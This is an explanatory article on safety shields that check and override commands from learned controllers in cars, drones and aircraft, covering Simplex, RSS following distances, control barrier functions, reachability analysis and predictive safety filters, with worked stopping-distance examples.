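# Physics-based safety shields as a fallback when learned experts disagree in autonomous systems

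## What is a safety shield, and why is one placed around learned controllers?

A safety shield is a component, usually software, that checks each command from a controller before it reaches the machine's motors or brakes. The shield uses a model of how the machine moves, or explicit rules, and changes or replaces any command that could lead to a collision. Engineers have put shields around autopilots, robot arms and even human pilots. Much of the recent interest comes from people who want to use learned controllers, because nobody can inspect a learned controller and work out everything it will do.

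A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data or from trial and error. In behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert and adjust the network until its commands match the expert's. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that turn out well. Neither method produces instructions that a reviewer could read. Training constrains the network's output in situations like those in the data. In other situations, such as an odd glare or a speed the expert never flew at, the output may be fine or badly wrong, and the command has the same format either way.

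### Why testing does not settle the matter

A learned drone controller can score well on recorded data and still fail in flight. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network to imitate an expert planner that had information the network lacked, using about 5.5 million recorded frames from simulated forests. On recordings held back from training, the network's commands were off by a median of 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions when it flew by itself.

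Lee found the cause by replacing the network's inputs with those from other moments. Replacing the last command sent to the drone changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, whereas replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The network had mostly learned to repeat the previous command. Repetition scores almost perfectly on recordings because an expert's command barely changes from one moment to the next, but in flight it doesn't steer the drone back once it starts to drift.

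Tests in which the controller actually flies would catch a fault as obvious as that one, and did, but they are much worse at catching rare events. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) discuss what self-driving car developers call the "long tail": dangerous situations so unusual that a statistical evaluation can miss them, even when the car fails in them every time. In commercial aviation, the strictest safety category covers failures that occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log that many hours, and retraining the network would restart the count.

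The other route is mathematical proof, which is difficult for large networks because the computation grows too large and because someone must first define correct behaviour formally. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that design, testing and verification together still leave a gap that something has to cover while the machine is running.

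### The parts, and one control cycle

A shielded system usually has a learned controller that proposes a command, a monitor that checks the machine's state and the proposed command, and a backup controller that can take over. The shield is the monitor and the logic that acts on its result. The fallback is the shield's transfer of control to the backup controller.

Backup controllers are deliberately simple, and may just brake to a stop, hover, or carry out a single fixed manoeuvre. Zheng and colleagues stress that the backup need not match the learned controller's abilities, but must be simple enough to analyse. A second copy of the same network would be a poor choice because an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too, which engineers call a common-cause failure. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), plain replication remains vulnerable to such correlated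 faults, which are common in learned components.

The monitor has to detect danger before a collision becomes unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer be saved by any action. The monitor therefore needs to track the boundary of the safe set, which contains the states from which some permitted action can keep the system out of danger at all later times. A parked robot has a safe set as long as it never moves, but it is hard to find one large enough for the robot to do its job. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not secure a safe merge.

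Lee's drone, in its later version with a shield, makes a good example of a full cycle. Its decisions come about 33 milliseconds apart.

1. The camera delivers a frame with colour and depth, and a network compresses it into 256 numbers.
2. Five small networks each forecast those numbers a tenth of a second ahead. The spread between their forecasts serves as a warning signal.
3. The rest of the learned controller combines the average forecast with the drone's own motion and the direction of the next waypoint. It puts out a short series of velocity and turning commands.
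4. A first safety layer slows the drone if the forecasts spread too far apart, or if the free distance ahead looks too short for braking.
5. The shield compares the command with a 15-second memory of surfaces that the depth camera has registered. The memory matters because the camera covers only 73 degrees. If the command leads too close to a remembered point, the shield alters the velocity. If the drone is already too close, the shield takes over and backs out along the path just flown.
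6. A conventional flight controller executes the result, which also returns to the learned controller as an input for the next cycle.

With the shield on, the simulated drone averaged about 1.3 metres per second, a speed at which it moves about four centimetres between decisions. It took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a new command and travelled about 30 centimetres in that time, so a shield that predicted only one decision cycle ahead would intervene too late.

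Under the simplest decision rule in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the shield predicts the next state that the proposed command would produce. If that state lies in a set of safe states where the backup controller can always keep the machine, the shield executes the command. Otherwise, it executes the backup's command. A machine that starts in the set never leaves it, because the shield passes only commands that keep it inside, and the backup's commands also keep it there. This proof requires an accurate model of the machine. The shield's main appeal is that the proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof.

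### From Simplex to runtime assurance and shielding

The idea is older than the current wave of neural networks. Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Lui Sha set out the principle behind it in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), which questioned the common belief that diversity in software brings robustness and proposed relying on simplicity instead.

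Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow program correct but cannot prove anything about a fast one. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add or delete items, and then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore always correct, however bad the fast program is.

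Control is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct". Sha (2008) argues in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it is enough to know that the simple controller can still stabilise the system after the command. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability, and "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt". Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the much older 747. The aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller could keep it stable, even while the normal controller is in use.

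Aerospace engineers developed the same pattern under the name runtime assurance. Its best-known product is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was a human, but the example also applies to learned controllers because the shield's logic doesn't depend on what produces the commands. ASTM has since published a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, and *GURU* (2026) describes the pattern's later use in spacecraft.

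Shielding in reinforcement learning has a separate origin in the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Researchers first built shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their surroundings, and the first work on learning agents followed around 2018. These agents especially needed protection because they learn by trying actions, some of which do damage.

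*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, explains shields using a delivery drone on a grid of cells. The designer marks the cells with buildings as unsafe. An algorithm then works backwards from them and marks as dangerous every cell where the wind could force a crash whatever the drone does. The remaining cells form the safe set. A "post-shield" replaces a bad action after the agent chooses it. A "pre-shield" gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In this literature, "shield" implies a proof. Other engineers use the word more loosely, and Lee states that the drone's shield has no formal guarantee.

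### Physics or rules, switching or filtering

Some shields use equations of motion to calculate whether the vehicle can still stop, given its speed, braking power and distance from an obstacle. Others enforce operating rules, such as a speed limit, a no-fly zone or a ban on changing lanes at a junction. Breaking one of these rules does not always cause immediate harm, whereas a vehicle that can no longer stop in time will hit what is in front of it.

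The two kinds can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a virtual boundary it must stay within. A modular design might avoid the ground first and cross the geofence in doing so, and whether that is acceptable depends on what lies beyond it. Most practical systems contain both kinds. Auto GCAS predicts trajectories from flight physics, but its requirements also forbid it to activate during landings or aerial refuelling.

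Shields also differ in how they intervene. A switching shield, as in Simplex, discards the proposed command and gives control to the backup. This is easy to analyse but can be rough in use. A car whose shield can only intervene with full braking is unpleasant to ride in, and near the boundary control may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which is called chatter. Some designs therefore latch, so the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds.

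A safety filter instead changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. In each cycle it solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest permitted command, often using barrier functions, which limit how fast the machine may approach the edge of its safe set. Hobbs and colleagues say filters intervene smoothly and avoid chatter, but Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter among their drawbacks. They can probably both be right, since a filter whose equations are smooth may still chatter when a computer solves them at intervals.

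Switching has a different drawback: the learned controller may operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover. The switching itself takes little computation. In tests with a behaviour-cloned controller, the switching logic of Jäger and colleagues took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. A shield can also combine switching with adjustment. Lee's shield adjusts velocities most of the time and takes over completely when the drone gets too close to something.

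### Several models at once

Many vehicles and robots run more than one learned model. Each model that proposes an action or a prediction for the same moment is called an expert. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, whose outputs engineers compare or average. For example, Lee's five forecasting networks are an ensemble with the same design but different random starting values. Disagreement is a number that measures how far apart the outputs are.

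A mixture of experts combines specialised models, with a router that sets the weight of each. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*, built one for highway driving. One expert is a learned policy, another reuses the plan from the previous step, and a third follows two standard traffic models for keeping distance and changing lanes. When the best plans from the previous step scatter widely, the router shifts weight to the rule-based expert. This resembles a fallback but is weaker than a shield, because the rule-based proposals still compete with the others inside a learned traffic simulation, so the final choice depends on learned parts.

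A shield checks whether a command is physically safe, such as whether a drone can carry it out from its current position and speed and still miss a tree. Disagreement among the learned experts is used to judge whether the current input is close enough to their training data for them to be reliable. The experts can agree on an unsafe command, or disagree when all the commands they propose are safe.

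Five forecasts can agree closely even when a drone is about to hit a tree it can no longer avoid. Lee calls ensemble disagreement a heuristic because the first network may compress an unfamiliar scene into numbers that resemble those from familiar scenes, so that all five forecasts agree. Lee therefore adds a braking limit computed from measured depth. Forecasts can also disagree when every available command is harmless, such as over an empty field at dusk with nothing within stopping distance. Zheng and colleagues accordingly treat high uncertainty as a reason to stop relying on a learned controller, but do not treat low uncertainty as a guarantee of safety.

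The physical check can also miss hazards, because it relies on sensor data. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the obstacle. If the depth camera misses a wire, a command that steers the drone into it passes the check, and disagreement among the learned experts' forecasts may be the only sign that something is wrong.

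## How do stopping distances and barrier functions limit a learned controller?

The simplest physical check is whether the vehicle could still stop in the free space ahead of it. The formula for the distance it needs is short. Most of the disagreement is over the formula's inputs, because designers have to assume how well the vehicle's brakes will work and how hard the driver in front might brake.

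### Stopping distance

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v and its brakes begin to act after a reaction time ρ (the Greek letter rho). It covers vρ metres before it starts to slow. If it then slows at a constant rate b, it takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over those seconds is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b) metres:

stopping distance = vρ + v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², a car travels 10 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking, for a total of 60. At half that speed it needs only 17.5 metres to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

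Tyre grip limits b to at most μg on a level road, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. In the driving simulations in *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a μ of 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.4 for a wet road and 0.2 for snow. With these values, the braking part of the stopping distance from 20 m/s is about 25, 51 and 102 metres.

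### The following distance in RSS

A car approaching a wall needs a gap of its full stopping distance, but it needs less behind another moving car, which also takes some distance to stop. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a rule for this case in its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, and its first rule is not to hit someone from behind.

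The rule considers a specific worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car happens to be accelerating, keeps accelerating throughout its reaction time, and then brakes only as hard as its designers can count on. The gap is safe if the cars would not touch even then:

gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car, which carries the shield.
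- v₂ is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b₁ is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b₂ is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.

A negative result counts as zero. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance, with an allowance for its acceleration, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. The proof that comparing the two stopping points is enough relies on the front car braking harder than the rear one. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

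If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the required gap depends on how each might accelerate or brake. Suppose the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 metres before braking, including 0.25 metres due to acceleration, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of driving, which happens to match the two-second rule.

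When the actual gap falls below this figure, RSS calls the situation dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may keep accelerating, within its limit, for the reaction time. It must then brake at b₁ or harder, or stay stopped if it has come to a halt, until the gap is safe again. The learned controller can therefore follow at 41 metres, but at 40 metres it is about to lose control of the brakes. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) models this as a Simplex architecture, in which a backup controller carries out the proper response. The learned controller regains control only when the gap exceeds the safe distance by a margin.

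### How the assumed braking changes the gap

The following table keeps both cars at 20 m/s, and the reaction time and acceleration as before, and varies only the two braking figures.

| Own braking, at least (m/s²) | Front-car braking, at most (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 95.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 |
| 4 | no limit | 65.4 |

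In this range, the required gap depends most on the rear car's own brakes. If they are half as effective as the designers assumed, the car needs more than twice the gap. Uncertainty about the front car has a smaller effect, adding at most 25 metres even if the front car is assumed to stop instantly.

The formula can also require too small a gap when the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that it compares only the cars' final positions. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the rear car stops in the shorter distance, so the original formula requires no gap. However, the rear car is still accelerating for the first half second while the front car is already slowing, and it keeps closing in for another three quarters of a second. The corrected formula from Koopman and colleagues requires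 a gap of 1.9 metres. Without that gap, the cars collide before they stop, in a manoeuvre that the original formula counts as safe.

Weather has a far larger effect. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s over a grid of braking limits, and the results range from 1.4 to 727 metres. The largest is for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. Other road users would hardly tolerate a shield that always assumed the worst and left half a kilometre in front of the car on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving the rule separately for the worst case within each. The only uncertainty left is then whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in.

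Yang and colleagues tried something close to this in simulation. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, labels the road in the front-camera image as dry, wet or snowy. A table converts the label to a friction coefficient, which sets b₁ in the RSS formula. Poor visibility adds to the margin. In the hardest test, a car ahead braked sharply to a stop on a dry road by day, on a wet road in heavy rain at night, or on snow. A controller with limits fixed for a dry road succeeded in 81.5% of its runs overall and in half of those on snow, while the controller with adaptive limits succeeded in all 54.

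The fixed following gap was nearly always long enough, so this result does not show that a longer one is needed. On snow, the controller with fixed limits mostly failed by braking and steering harder than the surface allowed and sliding out of its lane. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. In a bend of 60 metres' radius at 10 m/s, a car on snow uses 1.7 of its 2.0 m/s² just to follow the road. The two demands combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so about 1.0 m/s² is left for braking. A shield that checks braking and steering separately will not detect when together they exceed the available grip.

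The shield's limits now depend on a learned model, the kind of component the shield was supposed to guard against. Extra training raised the share of test images that the vision-language model labelled entirely correctly from 42.5% to 98.3%, but those images came from the same simulator as the training images. If the model labels snow as dry asphalt, the shield's limits will be based on four times the grip that the tyres have.

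### What if the driver in front breaks the assumptions?

The main objection to RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, is that its guarantee depends on b₂, which describes how hard the front car can brake. The rear car cannot know this value, and if the front car stops faster than the rule allows for, the proof fails and the cars may crash. Setting b₂ very high would cover nearly every car on the road but make driving extremely defensive.

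Koopman and colleagues list situations that break the assumptions. Few cars can brake harder than 1 g, but some with upgraded tyres or brakes probably can. A front car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The front car may also swerve and reveal a much slower car that is too close to avoid. Their most elaborate example is a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back into the car behind, which had left a large gap but is now sliding too.

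Defenders first reply that nobody can ensure future safety without such assumptions, a point made in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model. On this account, RSS is useful because it turns a question about the future into a condition the car can check now, from current speeds and distances. Mobileye says its cars use "reasonable worst-case assumptions within the range of realistic possibilities", much as a human driver does. The original paper also argues that regulators should choose the values, so that society decides openly what a driver may assume, and that they can choose different values for wet or icy roads.

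An IEEE standard, amended in 2025, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. A companion guide (IEEE, 2024) covers how to find and validate numerical values for them.

The first reply is correct, since a car that assumed nothing about its neighbours would have to stay parked. But it doesn't answer Koopman and colleagues, who accept that the rule needs assumptions (Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and paid for the research). They object that a limit which holds for most cars most of the time is statistical, and that calling it a worst case hides this. The proof covers the cars that respect the limit. The number that violate it has to be measured, and regulation can settle who is to blame for a resulting crash without preventing it.

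Like any physical check, RSS also depends on the sensors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule if the sensors miss the car ahead.

### Control barrier functions

RSS works as a switch, while safety filters intervene more gradually. Many of these filters rely on a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the mathematics to the 1940s in *Control Barrier Functions*, although the form engineers now use is much more recent.

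The function, written h, assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The shield then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ (gamma) is a rate constant, in units of one per second. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge itself. If γ is 1 and h falls as fast as the condition allows, h loses about 63% of its value every second and never reaches zero. In the general version, γh can be replaced by any function that is zero at the edge and always increases with h. h is a control barrier function only if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

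Some earlier versions required that h never fall anywhere, which is much too strict because a car could not drive towards a wall a kilometre away. The newer condition also brings the machine back if a gust or a sensor error pushes it out of the safe set. There h is negative, so −γh is positive and h has to rise.

With this condition, the filter's search for the closest permitted command becomes a quadratic program:

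minimise (u − u₀)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh, with u within the machine's physical limits

Here u₀ is the learned controller's command and u is the command sent to the machine. If u₀ already satisfies the condition, it is sent unchanged. When a command has several components, such as steering and acceleration, the program adds up the squared differences between u and u₀ for each component. For most vehicle models dh/dt depends linearly on u, which makes the problem quick to solve. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars in which quadratic programs for control ran 200 to 1,000 times a second.

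### A car 15 metres from an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 15 metres ahead. It can brake at up to 6 m/s², and its designers want it to stop at least 2 metres short. The learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 1 m/s².

A natural choice for h is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop, less the margin:

h = d − v²/(2b) − 2

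With d at 15, v at 10 and b at 6, the braking distance is 8.33 metres and h is 4.67 metres, so the car is still inside its safe set.

The shield next works out how fast h would change under a command u. The distance d shrinks at the car's speed v. The speed changes at the rate u, so the braking distance v²/(2b) changes at the rate vu/b. Together:

dh/dt = −v − vu/b = −10 − 1.67u

With γ at 1 per second, h may fall at no more than 4.67 metres per second. So −10 − 1.67u must be at least −4.67, and u can be at most −3.2 m/s². The proposed +1 would make h fall at 11.67 metres per second. The shield sends −3.2 to the brakes instead, because it is the closest value to +1 in the permitted range of −6 to −3.2.

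A twentieth of a second later, the car is moving at 9.84 m/s with 14.5 metres to go, and the acceleration limit has tightened to −3.3 m/s². If the learned controller keeps proposing to accelerate, the braking builds to about 4.4 m/s², below the 6 m/s² maximum, then eases as the car slows and approaches the 2-metre margin. A switching shield with the same maximum would have allowed the proposed acceleration of +1 m/s² until the car had just enough room left to stop, then braked at 6 m/s².

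If h were just the distance to the obstacle minus 2 metres, dh/dt would be −v whatever the command, so the program could not affect it. Ames and colleagues handle such cases by also constraining how dh/dt itself changes, but in this example including speed in h is enough. For a complicated robot there may be no formula for h, and Hsu and colleagues describe finding a valid h as an open research problem.

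### Choosing the rate constant

Rearranging the condition gives a general limit for this car:

u ≤ −b(1 − γh/v)

The shield starts braking a car travelling at steady speed when γh drops below v, so a smaller rate constant γ makes it brake earlier. The next table shows what happens if the learned controller holds 10 m/s instead of braking for the obstacle.

| Rate constant γ (per second) | Distance at which braking begins (m) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
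|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 6.0 |

At 10.3 metres, full braking would only just preserve the margin. A rate constant of 0.5 gives passengers a gentle stop, but it intervenes 20 metres earlier than necessary, when the learned controller might have been about to change lanes. A rate constant of 5 overrides the learned controller almost as late as possible, then brakes at close to the limit.

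The high setting also leaves little room for delay. Braking begins 2 metres before the last possible point, and the car covers that distance in 0.2 seconds. Lee's drone, in the previous section, took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command. With that delay, the car would travel 2.4 metres before the brakes acted, which is more than its margin. The worked example leaves out reaction time to keep the algebra short. A real design would also subtract vρ from h, as RSS does.

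### When no command satisfies the constraints

A quadratic program can fail to have a solution. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) makes its guarantee on the condition that, in every state, some command satisfies the constraint.

The barrier condition can have no solution within the car's limits if h leaves out the braking limit. Suppose the designers of the same car require it to stay at least one second's travel from the obstacle, so that h = d − v × 1 second. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, h is 2 metres, so the car is obeying the rule. But the barrier condition requires braking of 8 m/s², and the car can manage only 6. The stopping-distance version of h requires only 5 in the same position because it includes the braking limit.

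Ames, Xu and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when simulating adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a chosen speed until it catches up with slower traffic. With a barrier that enforced only the time gap, the car kept its distance but braked harder than passengers would accept. They then derived a new barrier from the permitted braking, so that a solution exists everywhere in the safe set. Their program can miss the chosen speed for a penalty, so a conflict between speed and safety never leaves it without a solution.

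The same idea works for other manoeuvres. The 2019 paper by Ames and colleagues defines h as the smallest clearance the machine would have during a fixed evasive manoeuvre if it began now. For a car that brakes fully, this gives the formula in the worked example. Under mild mathematical conditions, the evasive manoeuvre always satisfies the constraint, so the program has a solution whenever the machine is in the safe set.

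None of this helps if the car is suddenly outside its safe set. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 9 metres ahead of the car at 10 m/s. Then h is −1.33 metres, and the condition requires it to rise, which would take braking of 6.8 m/s². The car can brake at only 6 m/s², so the solver finds no solution, and the designers must have decided beforehand what the shield does next. The obvious choice is to clamp the command to the physical limit, a technique Hobbs and colleagues describe for keeping any controller within its machine's capabilities. Braking at 6 m/s², the car stops in 8.33 metres, 67 centimetres short of the pedestrian. The safety margin and the guarantee are lost, but nobody is hurt. If the pedestrian had stepped out 8 metres ahead, braking alone would not have been enough. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing self-driving cars, accounts for the possibility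 that a car may still be able to steer around something it can no longer stop for. A program that commands only acceleration cannot use that option.

Constraints can also contradict each other. One rule might require a car to brake for an obstacle while another requires it to speed up because someone is approaching fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule like the second and left it out of RSS because it could cause such conflicts. In their single-lane model, each nearby car only puts an upper limit on acceleration, so the shield can satisfy all the limits by applying the lowest one.

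## How does a shield keep an escape manoeuvre available?

Suppose the car from the previous section is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s², and has a stationary obstacle 15 metres ahead. Its shield blocks a command only if the car would hit the obstacle within the next half second. The learned controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², and the shield passes the command because the car would still be 9.9 metres from the obstacle half a second later. The shield also passes a second identical command, which leaves the car 4.5 metres away. The car is now doing 11 m/s and needs 10.1 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent the crash.

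Checking more steps of the learned controller's path does not guarantee that an escape remains available. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a three-state example. In the first state, the backup controller can safely stay there forever. The learned controller moves the system to a second state, which is harmless in itself, but from there both controllers lead to a crash. A one-step check allows this move because the crash comes later. A ten-step check fails in the same way if the system spends eleven steps in such harmless states before the unavoidable crash.

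The shield has to verify that a safe continuation exists after the proposed command. It can compute in advance all the states that have one, or search for one each time it receives a command.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the whole safe set before the machine moves. Designers first write a margin function g(x), which is negative if the state x is a failure and positive or zero otherwise. For the car, g is the distance to the obstacle minus the 2-metre margin. The computer then calculates a value function V(x), the smallest margin the machine will ever have from x onwards if the controller does as well as possible:

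V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

Here u is the command, d is a disturbance such as a gust, and f is the model that gives the next state. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the best next-step value the controller can guarantee under the worst-case disturbance. Hsu and colleagues describe this as a pursuit-evasion game, a kind of problem that Rufus Isaacs pioneered at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The controller is the evader, and the disturbance is the pursuer, chosen to drive the system into failure.

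V appears on both sides of the equation, so the computer solves it iteratively. It starts with V equal to g everywhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state until the values stop changing. Each pass accounts for one more future time step. A car at 10 m/s that is 5 metres from the obstacle starts with a value of 3 metres, which reflects only its current position. The value falls to −5.33 metres because the car needs 8.33 metres to stop. From 15 metres away, the final value is 4.67 metres, the same as the barrier function h in the previous section, since full braking is the car's best option.

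The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. The shield passes a learned command if the next state will be in that set even under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the command that leads to the highest V. If the model is right, no shield can guarantee safety while intervening less, because this one overrides only commands that could leave the largest possible safe set.

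However, the calculation grows rapidly with the number of variables, because the computer usually stores V on a grid of states. With 100 grid values for each variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 grid points, but six variables would give a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, and describing a drone's position, orientation and velocities takes twelve.

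### Model predictive shielding

A shield can avoid the grid by checking only the state that the machine is about to enter. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assumes a backup controller and a set of states in which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as standing still. In each cycle, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the learned command for one step.
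2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated machine comes safely to rest, the shield executes the learned command.
4. If the simulated machine reaches an unsafe state first, or the N steps run out, the shield executes the backup's command instead.

The next table applies this to the car, with half-second steps and a backup that brakes at 6 m/s². The car must stop 2 metres short of the obstacle, so it has 13 metres in which to stop.

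| Learned command (m/s²) | Distance in 0.5 s (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5.13 | 10.5 | 9.19 | 14.3 | rejected |
| 0 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 8.33 | 13.3 | rejected |
| −0.4 | 4.95 | 9.8 | 8.00 | 12.95 | accepted |
| −3.2 | 4.60 | 8.4 | 5.88 | 10.5 | accepted |

The barrier filter's braking of 3.2 m/s² from the previous section passes with 2.5 metres to spare, while braking at 0.4 m/s² only just passes.

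If the learned controller proposes +1, the backup brakes at full strength for half a second. That leaves the car at 7 m/s with 8.75 metres available. If the controller proposes +1 again, the car needs 8.3 metres in total, so the shield accepts. Half a second later, the shield has to reject the same command. The car brakes hard, speeds up a little and brakes hard again, which is the chatter that some switching shields prevent by latching. Bastani presents returning control quickly as an advantage, because a running robot that the backup has slowed can keep running without stopping first.

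When the shield rejects a command, the backup can take over, because the shield's check in the previous cycle showed that it could. The machine only has to start in a state where the backup can keep it safe. The computing time per cycle grows in proportion to N. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can safely treat the command as rejected.

Because the shield simulates the escape every time, the part of the backup that brings the machine to rest needs no separate proof. Where there is no obvious way to stop, such as braking, Bastani suggests training this part by reinforcement learning. A walking robot could learn to stop from a run, after which a simpler controller keeps it standing. The simpler controller does need a proof, because a machine at rest may not stay at rest. For example, the slightest push topples a pole balanced upright on a cart, so Bastani computes a region around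 the balance point within which feedback provably holds the pole up.

### Predictive safety filters

Model predictive shielding tries only one escape. A predictive safety filter searches for one, and changes the learned command as little as it can while keeping one open. The filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) propose in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* plans a sequence of n commands in every cycle:

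minimise (u₁ − c)²

subject to

- xᵢ = f(xᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) for every step i, starting from the current state x₀
- every state xᵢ permitted, and every command uᵢ within the machine's limits
- the last state xₙ in a terminal safe set

c is the learned controller's command, and u₁ to uₙ are the planned commands. The filter sends only u₁ to the machine and plans again in the next cycle. The terminal safe set can be small, as long as a simple controller can keep the machine safe there for ever. For the car, this set could be standing still at least 2 metres short of the obstacle.

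If the learned controller proposes +1 m/s², the predictive filter changes the first command to about −0.35 m/s², the closest value that still leaves room to stop. Model predictive shielding would have replaced the same proposal with −6 m/s². The predictive filter minimises only the change to the first command, so it uses up all the spare stopping distance, and half a second later full braking is the only safe option left. The barrier filter started braking at 3.2 m/s² and never needed more than about 4.4 m/s². To get a smooth stop from a predictive filter, a designer has to add smoothness to the objective.

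If the problem has no solution in one cycle but had one in the cycle before, the filter solves it with a horizon one step shorter. If the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan is a solution, so the machine can always follow that plan into the terminal safe set, where the simple controller takes over.

When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned path with a tube that widens at each step, and tighten the constraints until the tube stays clear of danger with a chosen probability. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that small deviations from the assumed model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation that may violate constraints at a penalty. This optimisation always has a solution, and it steers the machine back towards states where the original optimisation also has one.

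### Shields from temporal-logic rules

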